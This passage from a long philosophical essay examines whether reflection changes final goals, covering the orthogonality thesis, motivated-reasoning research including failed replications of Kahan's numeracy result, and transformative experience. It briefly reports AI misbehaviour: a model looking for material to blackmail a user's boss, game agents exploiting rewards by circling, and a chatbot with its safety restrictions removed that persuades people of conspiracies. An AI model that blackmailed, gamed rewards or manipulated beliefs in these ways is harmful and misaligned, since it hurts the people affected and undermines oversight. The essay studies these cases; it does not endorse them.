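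*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out when to expect an agent to change its own goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants. Suppose a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Alice knows that once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise. If she can see the machine rewrite its goal to make itself hate breaking promises, she will believe it, and the machine will do better by its old goal.

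On this account, how much an agent changes its goal depends on how powerful it is relative to other agents. An agent far more powerful than all others has no reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues expect an agent with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes, and one in fierce competition with its equals to give up nearly everything it originally wanted. Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to change its goal. It may simplify the goal so that it takes less space to store, or it may have wanted from the start to become a different sort of agent, for example a more compassionate one.

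In nearly all these cases, the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one. The paperclip maximiser becomes a sincere protector of ecosystems for the sake of paperclips. Reasoning changes its final goal, but the maximiser never discovers that ecosystems are worth more. So even if people's final goals change when they reflect, this alone would not show that reflection corrects those goals.

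### Häggström's answers to the four steps

Müller and Cannon asked which step an opponent would deny in going from being able to reflect on a goal to acting on a new one. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect. He expects it to reflect constantly on its instrumental goals and sometimes on its final goal. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal and thinks this may depend on its design. He mostly denies that it would revise that goal, which he thinks would happen rarely or never except under threats, bargains and similar pressures from other agents. If it did revise the goal, he holds that it would by definition act on the new one.

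This also lets him answer their complaint that the Go-playing machine is assumed to think of bribing its opponent but never of anything more important than Go. Häggström replies that the machine can consider the claim that killing all humans would be bad, but will reject it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false whenever killing them would not reduce the machine's wins. He thinks more intelligence would not make the machine more likely to accept the claim, just as it doesn't make people more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

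The reply works only if "bad" must mean bad by the machine's own standard. Häggström considers defining the word independently of the machine's goal, for example as "breaks the Ten Commandments". The machine could then agree that killing everyone would be bad and still not care. He accepts that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but he doubts there are.

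Humans revise their goals more readily than Häggström's paperclip maximiser would, and he sees this as a sign of confusion. People are unclear about what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. They try one aim after another until something seems to fit, which also makes them easy to influence. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to the maximiser is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

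The addict is a doubtful example, because many addicts badly want to be rid of their craving and so may have two strong goals in conflict rather than one clear one. Researchers could still test the wider suggestion that people revise their aims because they don't know what they want. If it is right, further reflection should change people less and less once they find out. If reflection keeps changing the aims of people who once seemed sure of them, unclear goals are a poor explanation.

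### Why the argument fits people less well

The paperclip maximiser has one final goal and knows exactly what it is. A lawyer who wants both to win cases and to be a good father has no single standard for judging whether he should care less about winning. The change would be a loss by the standard of his ambition but a gain by that of his love for his children. He can't settle the question by trying to preserve his goals until he has decided how much each one matters, which may be what he is reflecting on. Bostrom makes a related point when he says that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

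Many people also have goals about their own goals. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes, for example, will welcome a change in her desires. Bostrom's exception for agents that want to become a different sort of agent therefore applies to many people, though it may apply to few hypothetical machines.

The argument also applies only to changes that an agent chooses. A man who takes a job only for the salary may find after ten years that he cares about the work itself. He never compared two goals and picked one, so he never had a chance to defend the old goal against the new one.

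Häggström describes an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a supremely intelligent machine with the goal of maximising paperclips could not rise above that narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had that goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending. If the same answer were applied to people, no evidence could count against the theory. If a lifelong nationalist came to care about foreigners, a defender of the theory could say that his real goal had been to serve his nation until he found something better.

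Dung considers the objection that humans regularly reflect on their final goals and change them. One of his replies is that we could treat basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as humans' final goals. People don't revise these drives, so they would resemble the machine after all. Dung is right about the drives, since even a hunger striker still feels hungry. But a hunger striker is willing to starve for a cause, and it is hard to see how that cause could be a means to eating or breathing. The objection was about the many final goals people have besides their biological drives.

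Dung's other reply is that humans and machines may differ. He points out that engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximise a reward that the engineers define. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this earned them points. So these systems' goals come from outside their own reasoning, which may not be true of people's goals.

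This reply is more convincing, but it defends the thesis for machines by giving up any claim about humans. Even for machines it is incomplete, as Dung recognizes, because nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what reward it was trained on. If only some rewards can produce such broad abilities, then high intelligence would put some limits on a system's goals.

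### From what is possible to what is likely

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, we can infer little from it about how often great intelligence and terrible goals go together. Armstrong says he is defending a claim about which agents could exist, and is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely over time.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through the space of all possible goals as the agent reflects. If almost any goal can be a resting point, agents will tend to stay near where they began. If there is only one resting point, all agents will end up wanting the same thing. If there are a moderate number, an agent's starting point would influence where it ended up without fixing it. If there are none, its goal would never settle.

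Critics writing in 2026 accept that strange minds may be possible but argue that real ones develop differently. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claims that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. Animals evolved to notice what mattered for survival, such as food and predators, and to ignore most of the rest. They didn't first form a neutral picture of the world and then add preferences. Values therefore act as filters that determine what is relevant to an intelligent creature.

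Heylighen argues that an agent with a single fixed goal and no such filters would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has roughly 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to examine. The real world offers many more possibilities than a chessboard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid this problem by learning from human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values along with the knowledge. Such a model will normally continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with words like "morally wrong". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

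Heylighen's argument about filters is better than his conclusion. Chess programs do ignore most possible sequences of moves, but they select the relevant ones by whether they help to win. An agent may need hundreds of rules about what deserves attention, all serving one narrow final goal. Heylighen also accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, so the values it absorbed from human writing would not always control its choice of means. He is more persuasive about people, who have many conflicting values that keep each other in check. A change of circumstances can make a weaker value take priority. Reflection might do this too, by reminding someone of a value she was neglecting.

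*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues that training, self-improvement and competition with other agents are unlikely to produce a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, though it accepts that one could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. As the machine's understanding of physics deepened, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new terms. This would take effort, and the machine might lose to rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake. An older forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving a machine an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

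Competition of this kind can change which goals are common without changing any agent's mind. If paperclip maximisers die out and power-seekers multiply, power-seeking becomes more common even though no paperclip maximiser has reconsidered its goal. The essay's author also concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might defeat all its rivals early and then face little competition, and regards this possibility as the central point of dispute.

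*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also offers evidence about individuals, drawn from human history. Evolution gave people a desire for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants took up abstract mathematics and mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. The essay infers that thinking transforms the desires it starts from. It also says what would count against this, including a finding that reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans. These achievements can't settle the matter, because a simple desire for status could explain much of the work behind them. Even when someone takes up chess to impress her friends and ends up loving the game, years of play may have changed her without any reflection on why she played.

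## The view that reasoning protects commitments already held

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. For example, a woman who has always voted for the same party reads a study suggesting that the party's housing policy has raised rents. She looks for a flaw, finds one, and stops worrying. She would not have looked for one if the study had supported the policy.

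If Hume was right, people who reason well should at least get their facts right, because they need accurate beliefs to get what they want. On the protective view, they may not, because some of the things they want, such as a clear conscience or the respect of their friends, are easier to keep if they believe something false. Some psychologists go further and say that clever people are especially hard to persuade, because they are better at defending what they already believe.

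### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes two motives people bring to a question. People who want an accurate answer use the methods they consider most appropriate, while those who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it, perhaps by searching their memory for helpful examples or being stricter with unwelcome evidence. In one experiment Kunda describes, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, to whom the warning did not apply, caffeine consumption made no such difference.

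Kunda also thinks that people can believe what they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A heavy coffee drinker can tell herself that one article about the harms of coffee proves little, but she would struggle to dismiss twenty good studies. This limit makes the effect of intelligence hard to predict, because a cleverer person can build better justifications but may also be quicker to notice bad ones.

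In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt makes the stronger claim that moral reasoning usually resembles a lawyer defending a client more than a judge looking for the truth. He describes a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention the danger of inbreeding, then remember the contraception. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but they just know it is wrong.

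Some listeners may doubt that siblings could do this without coming to harm, in which case their reasons are better than they seem. The story is also better evidence about where people's reasons come from than about whether reasons can change their minds. Haidt accepts that other people's arguments can change a person's moral intuitions, but he thinks people seldom reason their own way to a judgement that goes against their intuitions. He thinks this may be common only among philosophers, who are trained to follow an argument even to a disturbing conclusion.

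In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Someone preparing a case has little use for objections to it, so people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. People are more demanding when they listen to someone else's case, because a listener who accepts bad arguments is easy to mislead.

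Mercier and Sperber's best evidence comes from puzzles that people solve better in groups. In one, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most pick E and 4, or E alone. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About one person in ten solves this alone, but most groups solve it after discussion.

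The answer to the puzzle doesn't matter to anyone's friends, so a group's success on it doesn't show that the group would do equally well on a question that divides it. But if Mercier and Sperber are right, examining one's aims alone is a poor way to find out what is wrong with them, and discussing them with someone who disagrees would be better.

### Why it can pay to be wrong

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, studies factual questions whose answers have become signs of political loyalty. He uses the term identity-protective cognition for motivated reasoning that serves to keep a person's standing in a group that holds a certain belief. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that such reasoning can be perfectly rational for the individual.

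A rancher whose neighbours all think climate change is a hoax would suffer almost no harm from being wrong about it himself, because his vote, purchases and opinions are too insignificant to affect the temperature. But if he decides the scientists are right and says so, his neighbours may stop trusting him and take their business elsewhere. He therefore does better for himself by interpreting the evidence as they do. If everyone does this, voters will be slow to agree on the facts they need to protect themselves, but the rancher can't prevent that by changing his own mind.

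The argument applies only where a belief marks someone as a member of a group and has little other effect on her life. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans of all parties agree that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. A patient who gets that wrong may die, and the mistake won't improve her standing with her friends.

Kahan and colleagues describe identity-protective cognition as a psychological defence that steers people away from beliefs that could alienate them from those they depend on. On this account, the rancher doesn't weigh the consequences of dissent and then decide what to think. He could just pretend to agree with his neighbours, but most people would find it tiring to pretend for years in front of everyone they know, so the account is plausible. However, showing that such a defence would be useful is not enough to show that people have it.

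From this argument, Kahan and colleagues predict that people who are good with numbers will disagree more about science, because they have the same reasons as everyone else to side with their group and are better able to find support for its position. They should disagree less if, as many commentators believe, these disputes come from the public's poor understanding of evidence.

### Skin cream and gun control

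In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability and disposition to use numbers well, with a set of word problems. The average participant solved 3.7 of them, and only about a tenth solved seven or more. Each participant then saw the results of an invented experiment and said what they showed. In one version, researchers had given some patients a new cream for a skin rash and left others untreated. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers in the table:

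| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to work out from them whether the cream worked. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of the 128 untreated patients, so those who used it were more likely to get worse. Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because 223 of its users got better and only 75 got worse. Others make the same mistake by comparing the 223 users who got better with the 107 untreated patients who did. The researchers swapped the two column headings for other participants, so that the same numbers showed that the cream helped.

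The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table showing how many cities had a rise or fall in crime, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 percent) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84 percent). Crime was therefore more likely to fall in cities with a ban, although the ban looks like a failure at first glance. Again, swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer.

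Fifty-nine percent of all participants got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream version, more numerate participants did better regardless of their politics, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. On the gun version, only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth did.

Numeracy helped much more on the gun version when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who solved seven of the numeracy problems with people who solved three. The table below gives the more numerate group's estimated advantage in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error.

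| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

As a result, highly numerate partisans were further apart than less numerate ones. Among the less numerate, people whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it went against. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points.

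Kahan and colleagues suggest that this happens because people do the arithmetic when they dislike their first impression. Suppose a conservative and a liberal, both good enough with numbers to work out the percentages, look at the table in which crime rose in 223 cities with a ban. At first glance, the ban seems to have failed. The conservative expected this, so he stops there, but the liberal doesn't like it, so she works out the percentages and finds the correct answer, which is that the ban helped.

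Participants with low numeracy did much worse than the more numerate even when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues argue from this that participants were not simply giving the answer that suited their side without looking at the numbers, since people with low numeracy could have done that just as easily.

The result is imprecise and needs replication. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The estimates for liberals are also too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for the more numerate when the answer was unwelcome.

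### Attempts to repeat the result

Several teams tried to reproduce Kahan's result, and most did not find the effect. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people interpreted political data in a biased way, but the more numerate were not the most biased. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration and found no extra polarisation among the highly numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found that Democrats and Republicans answered correctly about equally often. An Australian study of climate change did reproduce Kahan's result.

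Kahan objected to how people described these studies. In emails that appeared in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told Ballarini and Sloman that it was misleading to say they had failed to replicate his finding, because their sample was smaller than his and varied differently in numeracy and ideology. His complaint is reasonable, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, especially one that appears only in a comparison of the few highly numerate people on each side.

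The complaint applies less to later work. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) fixed their analysis plan in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, they tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, though others consider the results mixed.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023) to meet Kahan's objections. They tested 2,355 Americans from a panel recruited at random from the whole population, and one of the original researchers confirmed that such a sample would be representative enough. Each participant considered one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables used the same numbers as Kahan's.

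Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the subject Kahan studied, this political bias was if anything smaller among more numerate people, the opposite of Kahan's result. It was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Only the question about taxes produced a pattern like Kahan's, and that too could easily have been chance.

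Yu and Opfer tested another 1,000 Americans and also found no reliable sign that numeracy increased the effect of political identity. They showed some participants the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, and 56 percent of them answered correctly, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the table. The lines helped as much when the data were about skin cream as when they were about guns. Many of the wrong answers in these experiments therefore probably come from the difficulty of comparing fractions rather than from politics.

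*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique of Kahan's account, says the science is hardly settled. That may be too generous to the original finding, because Stagnaro and colleagues addressed Kahan's main objections and still found no motivated numeracy effect. Their estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

Kahan and his colleagues also cite surveys in which Americans with more education or scientific knowledge are more divided along party lines over matters such as climate change. Those gaps remain despite the failed replications, but they may arise simply because people who follow science and politics closely know better what their own side thinks. The pattern also doesn't hold for every issue. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on many of the controversial scientific issues they studied. People who reasoned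 better tended to hold beliefs closer to the scientific consensus.

### Loyalty or ordinary expectations

Even a successful replication would leave open what caused the bias. An accountant who expects a company's costs to be about £40,000 will recheck a total of £90,000, but she may overlook a mistake in a total of £41,000. She doesn't need to want low costs to do this, because the surprising total is more likely to contain an error and it makes sense to check it first.

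Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object that in experiments like Kahan's, liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in their loyalties. A liberal who has read for years that gun bans work may recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as the accountant would, even if she doesn't care what other liberals think of her. If numerate people rely more on what they already believe, perhaps because they have better grounds for it, the results will look the same as if they were defending their group.

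People with different prior beliefs can also still disagree after interpreting the same evidence correctly. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that gun bans reduce crime, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both read a study concluding that bans don't reduce crime, and both think such a study is three times as likely to reach that conclusion if bans don't reduce crime as if they do. By the rules of probability, the first person should now put the chance that bans work at 57 percent and the second at 8 percent. They still disagree about whether bans probably work, even though neither has reasoned to protect an existing commitment.

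One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations matter. Participants were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed that the ban reduced crime, after controlling for politics and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to be ineffective.

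To separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs on reasoning, researchers have to measure both. Tappin and colleagues did so in three studies. After controlling for prior beliefs, they found that political identity still affected people's reasoning, but they found no evidence that it affected better reasoners more. Better reasoners did tend to be more influenced by their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues, who also measured both, found that participants were 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics and 6 points more accurate when it matched their earlier opinion. Numeracy changed neither figure.

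Yu and Opfer did find that, as numeracy rose, participants became better at reading data that agreed with their previously stated opinions than data that didn't. This happened even with the skin cream, where a person's opinion wouldn't affect their friendships. But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and on the skin-cream problem 61 percent of participants answered correctly when the data contradicted their opinion, compared with only 37 percent when the data agreed with it. People protecting their opinions would have done the reverse, so the link needs to be replicated before it can support much.

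Measuring prior beliefs doesn't fully settle the matter either. A conservative may expect gun bans to fail because he has spent twenty years trusting his own side and ignoring everyone else. If so, his loyalty shaped his reasoning long before the study, and a researcher who controls for his prior beliefs also removes part of the effect of his loyalty.

### The claim that intelligence gives little protection

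The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a weaker claim than Kahan about myside bias, the tendency to produce and evaluate arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that more intelligent people show about as much of this bias as anyone else, whereas Kahan predicts that they will show more.

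In one of Stanovich's examples, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another vehicle in a crash, and about three-quarters thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about half thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores showed the same preference for their own country.

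Stagnaro and colleagues' results fit Stanovich's claim well. More numerate people answered more accurately, but the gap in accuracy between problems with welcome and unwelcome answers stayed about the same. For example, a weak reasoner might get 45 percent of welcome problems and 36 percent of unwelcome ones right, while a strong reasoner might get 65 and 56 percent. The strong reasoner would be much better informed, even about facts she dislikes, but she would still do 9 points better when the answer favoured her side.

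In *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021), Stanovich adds that people who are biased about one issue are not necessarily biased about others. Their bias on an issue depends more on how strongly they feel about it than on their general ability or open-mindedness. If so, people will find it hardest to think fairly about the commitments they care about most, and those who have learned to think carefully about medicine or engineering may not do so about politics.

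### Arguments that moved conspiracy believers

Believers in conspiracy theories seem to be among the hardest people to persuade. They often know a lot about their subject and can answer every standard objection. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suspected that many of them had never heard a good reply to the particular evidence that convinced them. They tested this on 2,190 Americans in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

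Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated how likely the theory was to be true. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory by addressing that evidence. For example, a man who thought the World Trade Center towers must have been demolished because jet fuel can't melt steel would read that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Participants in a control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

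Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the believers ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true. Even people who said the theory was important to their worldview changed their minds somewhat. The conversation did not reduce belief when participants named conspiracies that had really happened, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the chatbot wrote.

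Follow-up experiments suggest that the evidence accounted for most of the chatbot's effect. The same researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it lost its effect when they stopped it from using facts. In a later study with other colleagues, they told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. Those conversations worked about as well, so a belief that machines are neutral was not the only reason people changed their minds.

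These results count against the idea that people mostly use reasoning to defend what they already believe. They fit Kunda's account better, since someone who runs out of reasonable-looking justifications has to change their view somewhat. They also fit Mercier and Sperber's account, because the objections came from a chatbot rather than from the believers themselves. But most believers still thought their theory was probably true after the conversation. A private exchange with a chatbot also removes the pressure from friends and neighbours that Kahan describes.

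Arguments can also move people towards false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its safety restrictions removed, the chatbot raised belief in the theories about as much as it could lower it.

### From protected beliefs to protected goals

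None of these experiments tested whether people protect their final goals. Most of the liberals and conservatives who looked at Kahan's table presumably wanted less crime but disagreed about whether a ban would achieve it. If loyalty distorted their reading of the numbers, it affected their choice of means.

Such a distortion could still stop someone from acting on the goals she already has. The woman in the housing example may support her party because she wants poor families to have somewhere to live. If its policy raises rents, then by her own standard she ought to oppose it. But as long as she keeps finding flaws in the studies, she will go on working against what she wants. For reflection to correct this, she would only need to learn what her party was doing, and her final goal could stay the same.

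If Kahan is right about the cause, her desire for her friends' good opinion is also protecting her belief. This fits Hume's view, because her reasoning would be serving one of her goals at the expense of another. She may never have compared the two goals. She could do so by asking herself whether she would still believe in the policy if all her friends gave it up. The experimenters asked people about data tables, but never asked whether they were happy to let their friends decide what they believed.

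Final goals might be easier to protect than factual beliefs. By Kunda's account, people are limited by the need to find a reasonable justification. In the gun experiment, anyone who works out the percentages will see that the easy answer is wrong. No similar calculation can show a man that he cares too much about his country's glory, so he can probably go on justifying that goal for longer. On the other hand, many final goals do not mark a person as a member of a group. If he comes to care more about music than about money, he may lose no friends and so have no social reason to resist the change.

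The conspiracy experiment also leaves goals mostly untouched. A man who spends his evenings trying to expose a government plot may stop once he learns there was no plot, which would be a large change in how he lives. But he may want to expose powerful liars as much as ever, and start looking for others.

A better test would be to refute someone's reasons for a commitment and see what she does next. Suppose a woman accepts that her party's policy raised rents. If she then leaves the party, she probably supported it as a means of housing the poor. She might instead say that the party's real achievement was in schools and, when that reason fails too, that it at least kept the other side out. Some communists found new reasons for loyalty in this way after each disappointment. If she kept replacing her reasons, it would be reasonable to conclude that they were not why she was loyal, and that she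 wanted to belong to the party for its own sake.

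## The view that reflection changes values in no fixed direction

Williams thought that the outcome of deliberation depends on the motives a person starts with. Some philosophers go further and think that even the same person could end up with different aims, depending on how she reflects, what she reads first and whose company she keeps. If so, reflection may change people a great deal, but we could infer little about what someone now wants from the fact that she has reflected.

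### Several ideal versions of one person

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may be no single answer to what a person would value after an ideal process of reflection. If a paperclip maximiser's goal is written into its program, engineers can make it smarter and better informed without changing that goal. People have no written goal to hold fixed, only a tangle of desires, habits and loyalties. The ideal process is supposed to turn these into coherent goals, but different processes could produce different goals from the same person.

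Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it, she may regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live. The example raises the question of whether her ideal process of reflection should include the novel.

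She could settle this by using the process she favours now, but she may be torn between several, or find that her favourite would make her give up something she loves. She could instead use a process she would approve of after going through it. That rules out very few processes, because once the novel has made her an egoist, she will probably be glad she read it.

Carlsmith thinks reflection is unlikely to lead people to some values. For example, he doubts that many ideal versions of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and versions that disagree about much else could agree in not wanting this. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which to listen to. His cases are imaginary, so they can't show how often real people's reflection diverges.

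### One reader and two orders of experience

Suppose we could score a woman's concern for strangers from 0 to 100, and she starts at 50. She will read an egoist novel and spend a week volunteering at a children's hospital. The novel lowers her score by 20 points. The week at the hospital raises her score by half its current value, because the more she already cares, the more she notices what the children need.

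If she volunteers first, her score rises to 75 and the novel then brings it down to 55. If she reads the novel first, her score falls to 30 and the hospital brings it back up only to 45. She might hope to remove the difference by going through both experiences again in the same order, but with these invented numbers it grows:

| Times through both | Hospital first | Novel first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
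| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 63 | 38 |
| 3 | 74 | 26 |
| 4 | 80 | 9 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 |

The order matters because each experience changes how much the next one affects her. If the hospital always added 25 points, she would have 55 after the first round in either order. Her starting point matters too. Whichever experience came first, she would end up caring a great deal if she started at 70 and would stop caring if she started at 30.

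Beliefs about facts should not depend on order in this way. Someone who follows the rules of probability and reads two studies of gun bans will reach the same estimate whichever she reads first. But there is no agreed rule for how much a week in a hospital should change what a person cares about.

The company people keep may affect their values as much as what they read. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves*, research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. An emigrant who examines her aims after ten years abroad may therefore reach different conclusions from those she would have reached at home. But the shift is only indirect evidence about reflection, because people can pick up their neighbours' values without examining their own.

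### Decisions that change the person who makes them

*Opting*, a mid-1980s essay by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, discusses decisions such as Edward VIII's choice to give up the throne for the woman he loved. Such a decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires, and reversing it is impossible or prohibitively difficult. The person knows both things when deciding. Afterwards, they remember the life they turned down and may use it to judge how well the chosen one has gone.

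Ullmann-Margalit contrasts these decisions with conversion and drifting. A convert typically feels that she has no choice, and comes to see her old life as wrong or wicked. A drifter makes one small decision after another and sees only in retrospect how much they mattered. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study indicating that lawbreakers often drift into crime without ever deciding to become criminals. So a person's values can change completely without her weighing them against any others.

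Someone who weighs her options can only choose by her present beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her rationality base. The decision will replace this base with another, and she can't know in advance what the new one will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual standard of rational choice, under which people should pick the best option by their own beliefs and desires, doesn't fit such cases.

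She thinks a person may still be able to choose reasonably by breaking the decision into small, reversible steps. A woman could live with a man before marrying him, or teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. This is sensible advice, but the small steps may also change the woman. After a year of living together, she will judge the marriage partly by wants she acquired during that year, and unless she notices this, she may be drifting.

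L. A. Paul (2015) raises a related problem in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. She argues that people choosing whether to have a child can't estimate the value of parenthood, even roughly, by imagining what it would be like for them until they have had one. Many people try to make the choice this way. Standard decision theory requires such an estimate, because a person using it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

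Paul compares people who have never had a child to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. Paul therefore argues that it is not rational to choose or reject parenthood because of how one imagines it. Her argument doesn't cover people whose other reasons are strong enough to outweigh whatever the experience turns out to be like.

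The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections to Paul's principle. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. Paul answered Harman that a person with enough such experience may already have been through the transformation. This reply preserves Paul's principle but leaves open how many prospective parents it applies to.

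Even someone who predicts the change correctly may not know how to choose. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He finally had a child, became boring too, and was happy. He had foreseen the change, so his difficulty was whether to judge by his present tastes or his future ones. A post on Oxford University Press's blog considers a compromise between the two, but raises the question of how anyone would work it out. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would have judged by its present goal and refused to change. The man went ahead, and nothing in the story suggests that he reasoned badly.

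In these examples, most of the change comes from living a new life rather than from thinking about it. Reflection may help a person decide which life to choose, but she can't foresee everything she will want once she is living it. Some philosophers think this is also true of religious and political conversion.

### Reasoning towards a value not yet held

Agnes Callard argues that people can reason their way to new values. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) summarises her account of aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. For example, a woman might go to classical concerts because she suspects she is missing something in the music. Callard says that an aspirant has an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good", and calls reasons based on this partial grasp "proleptic".

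If Callard is right, a person can rationally change her values without knowing beforehand exactly what she will gain. The concert-goer can keep learning to hear what is good in Brahms with only an inkling that the music is worth the effort, even if she doesn't know how much she will enjoy it in five years.

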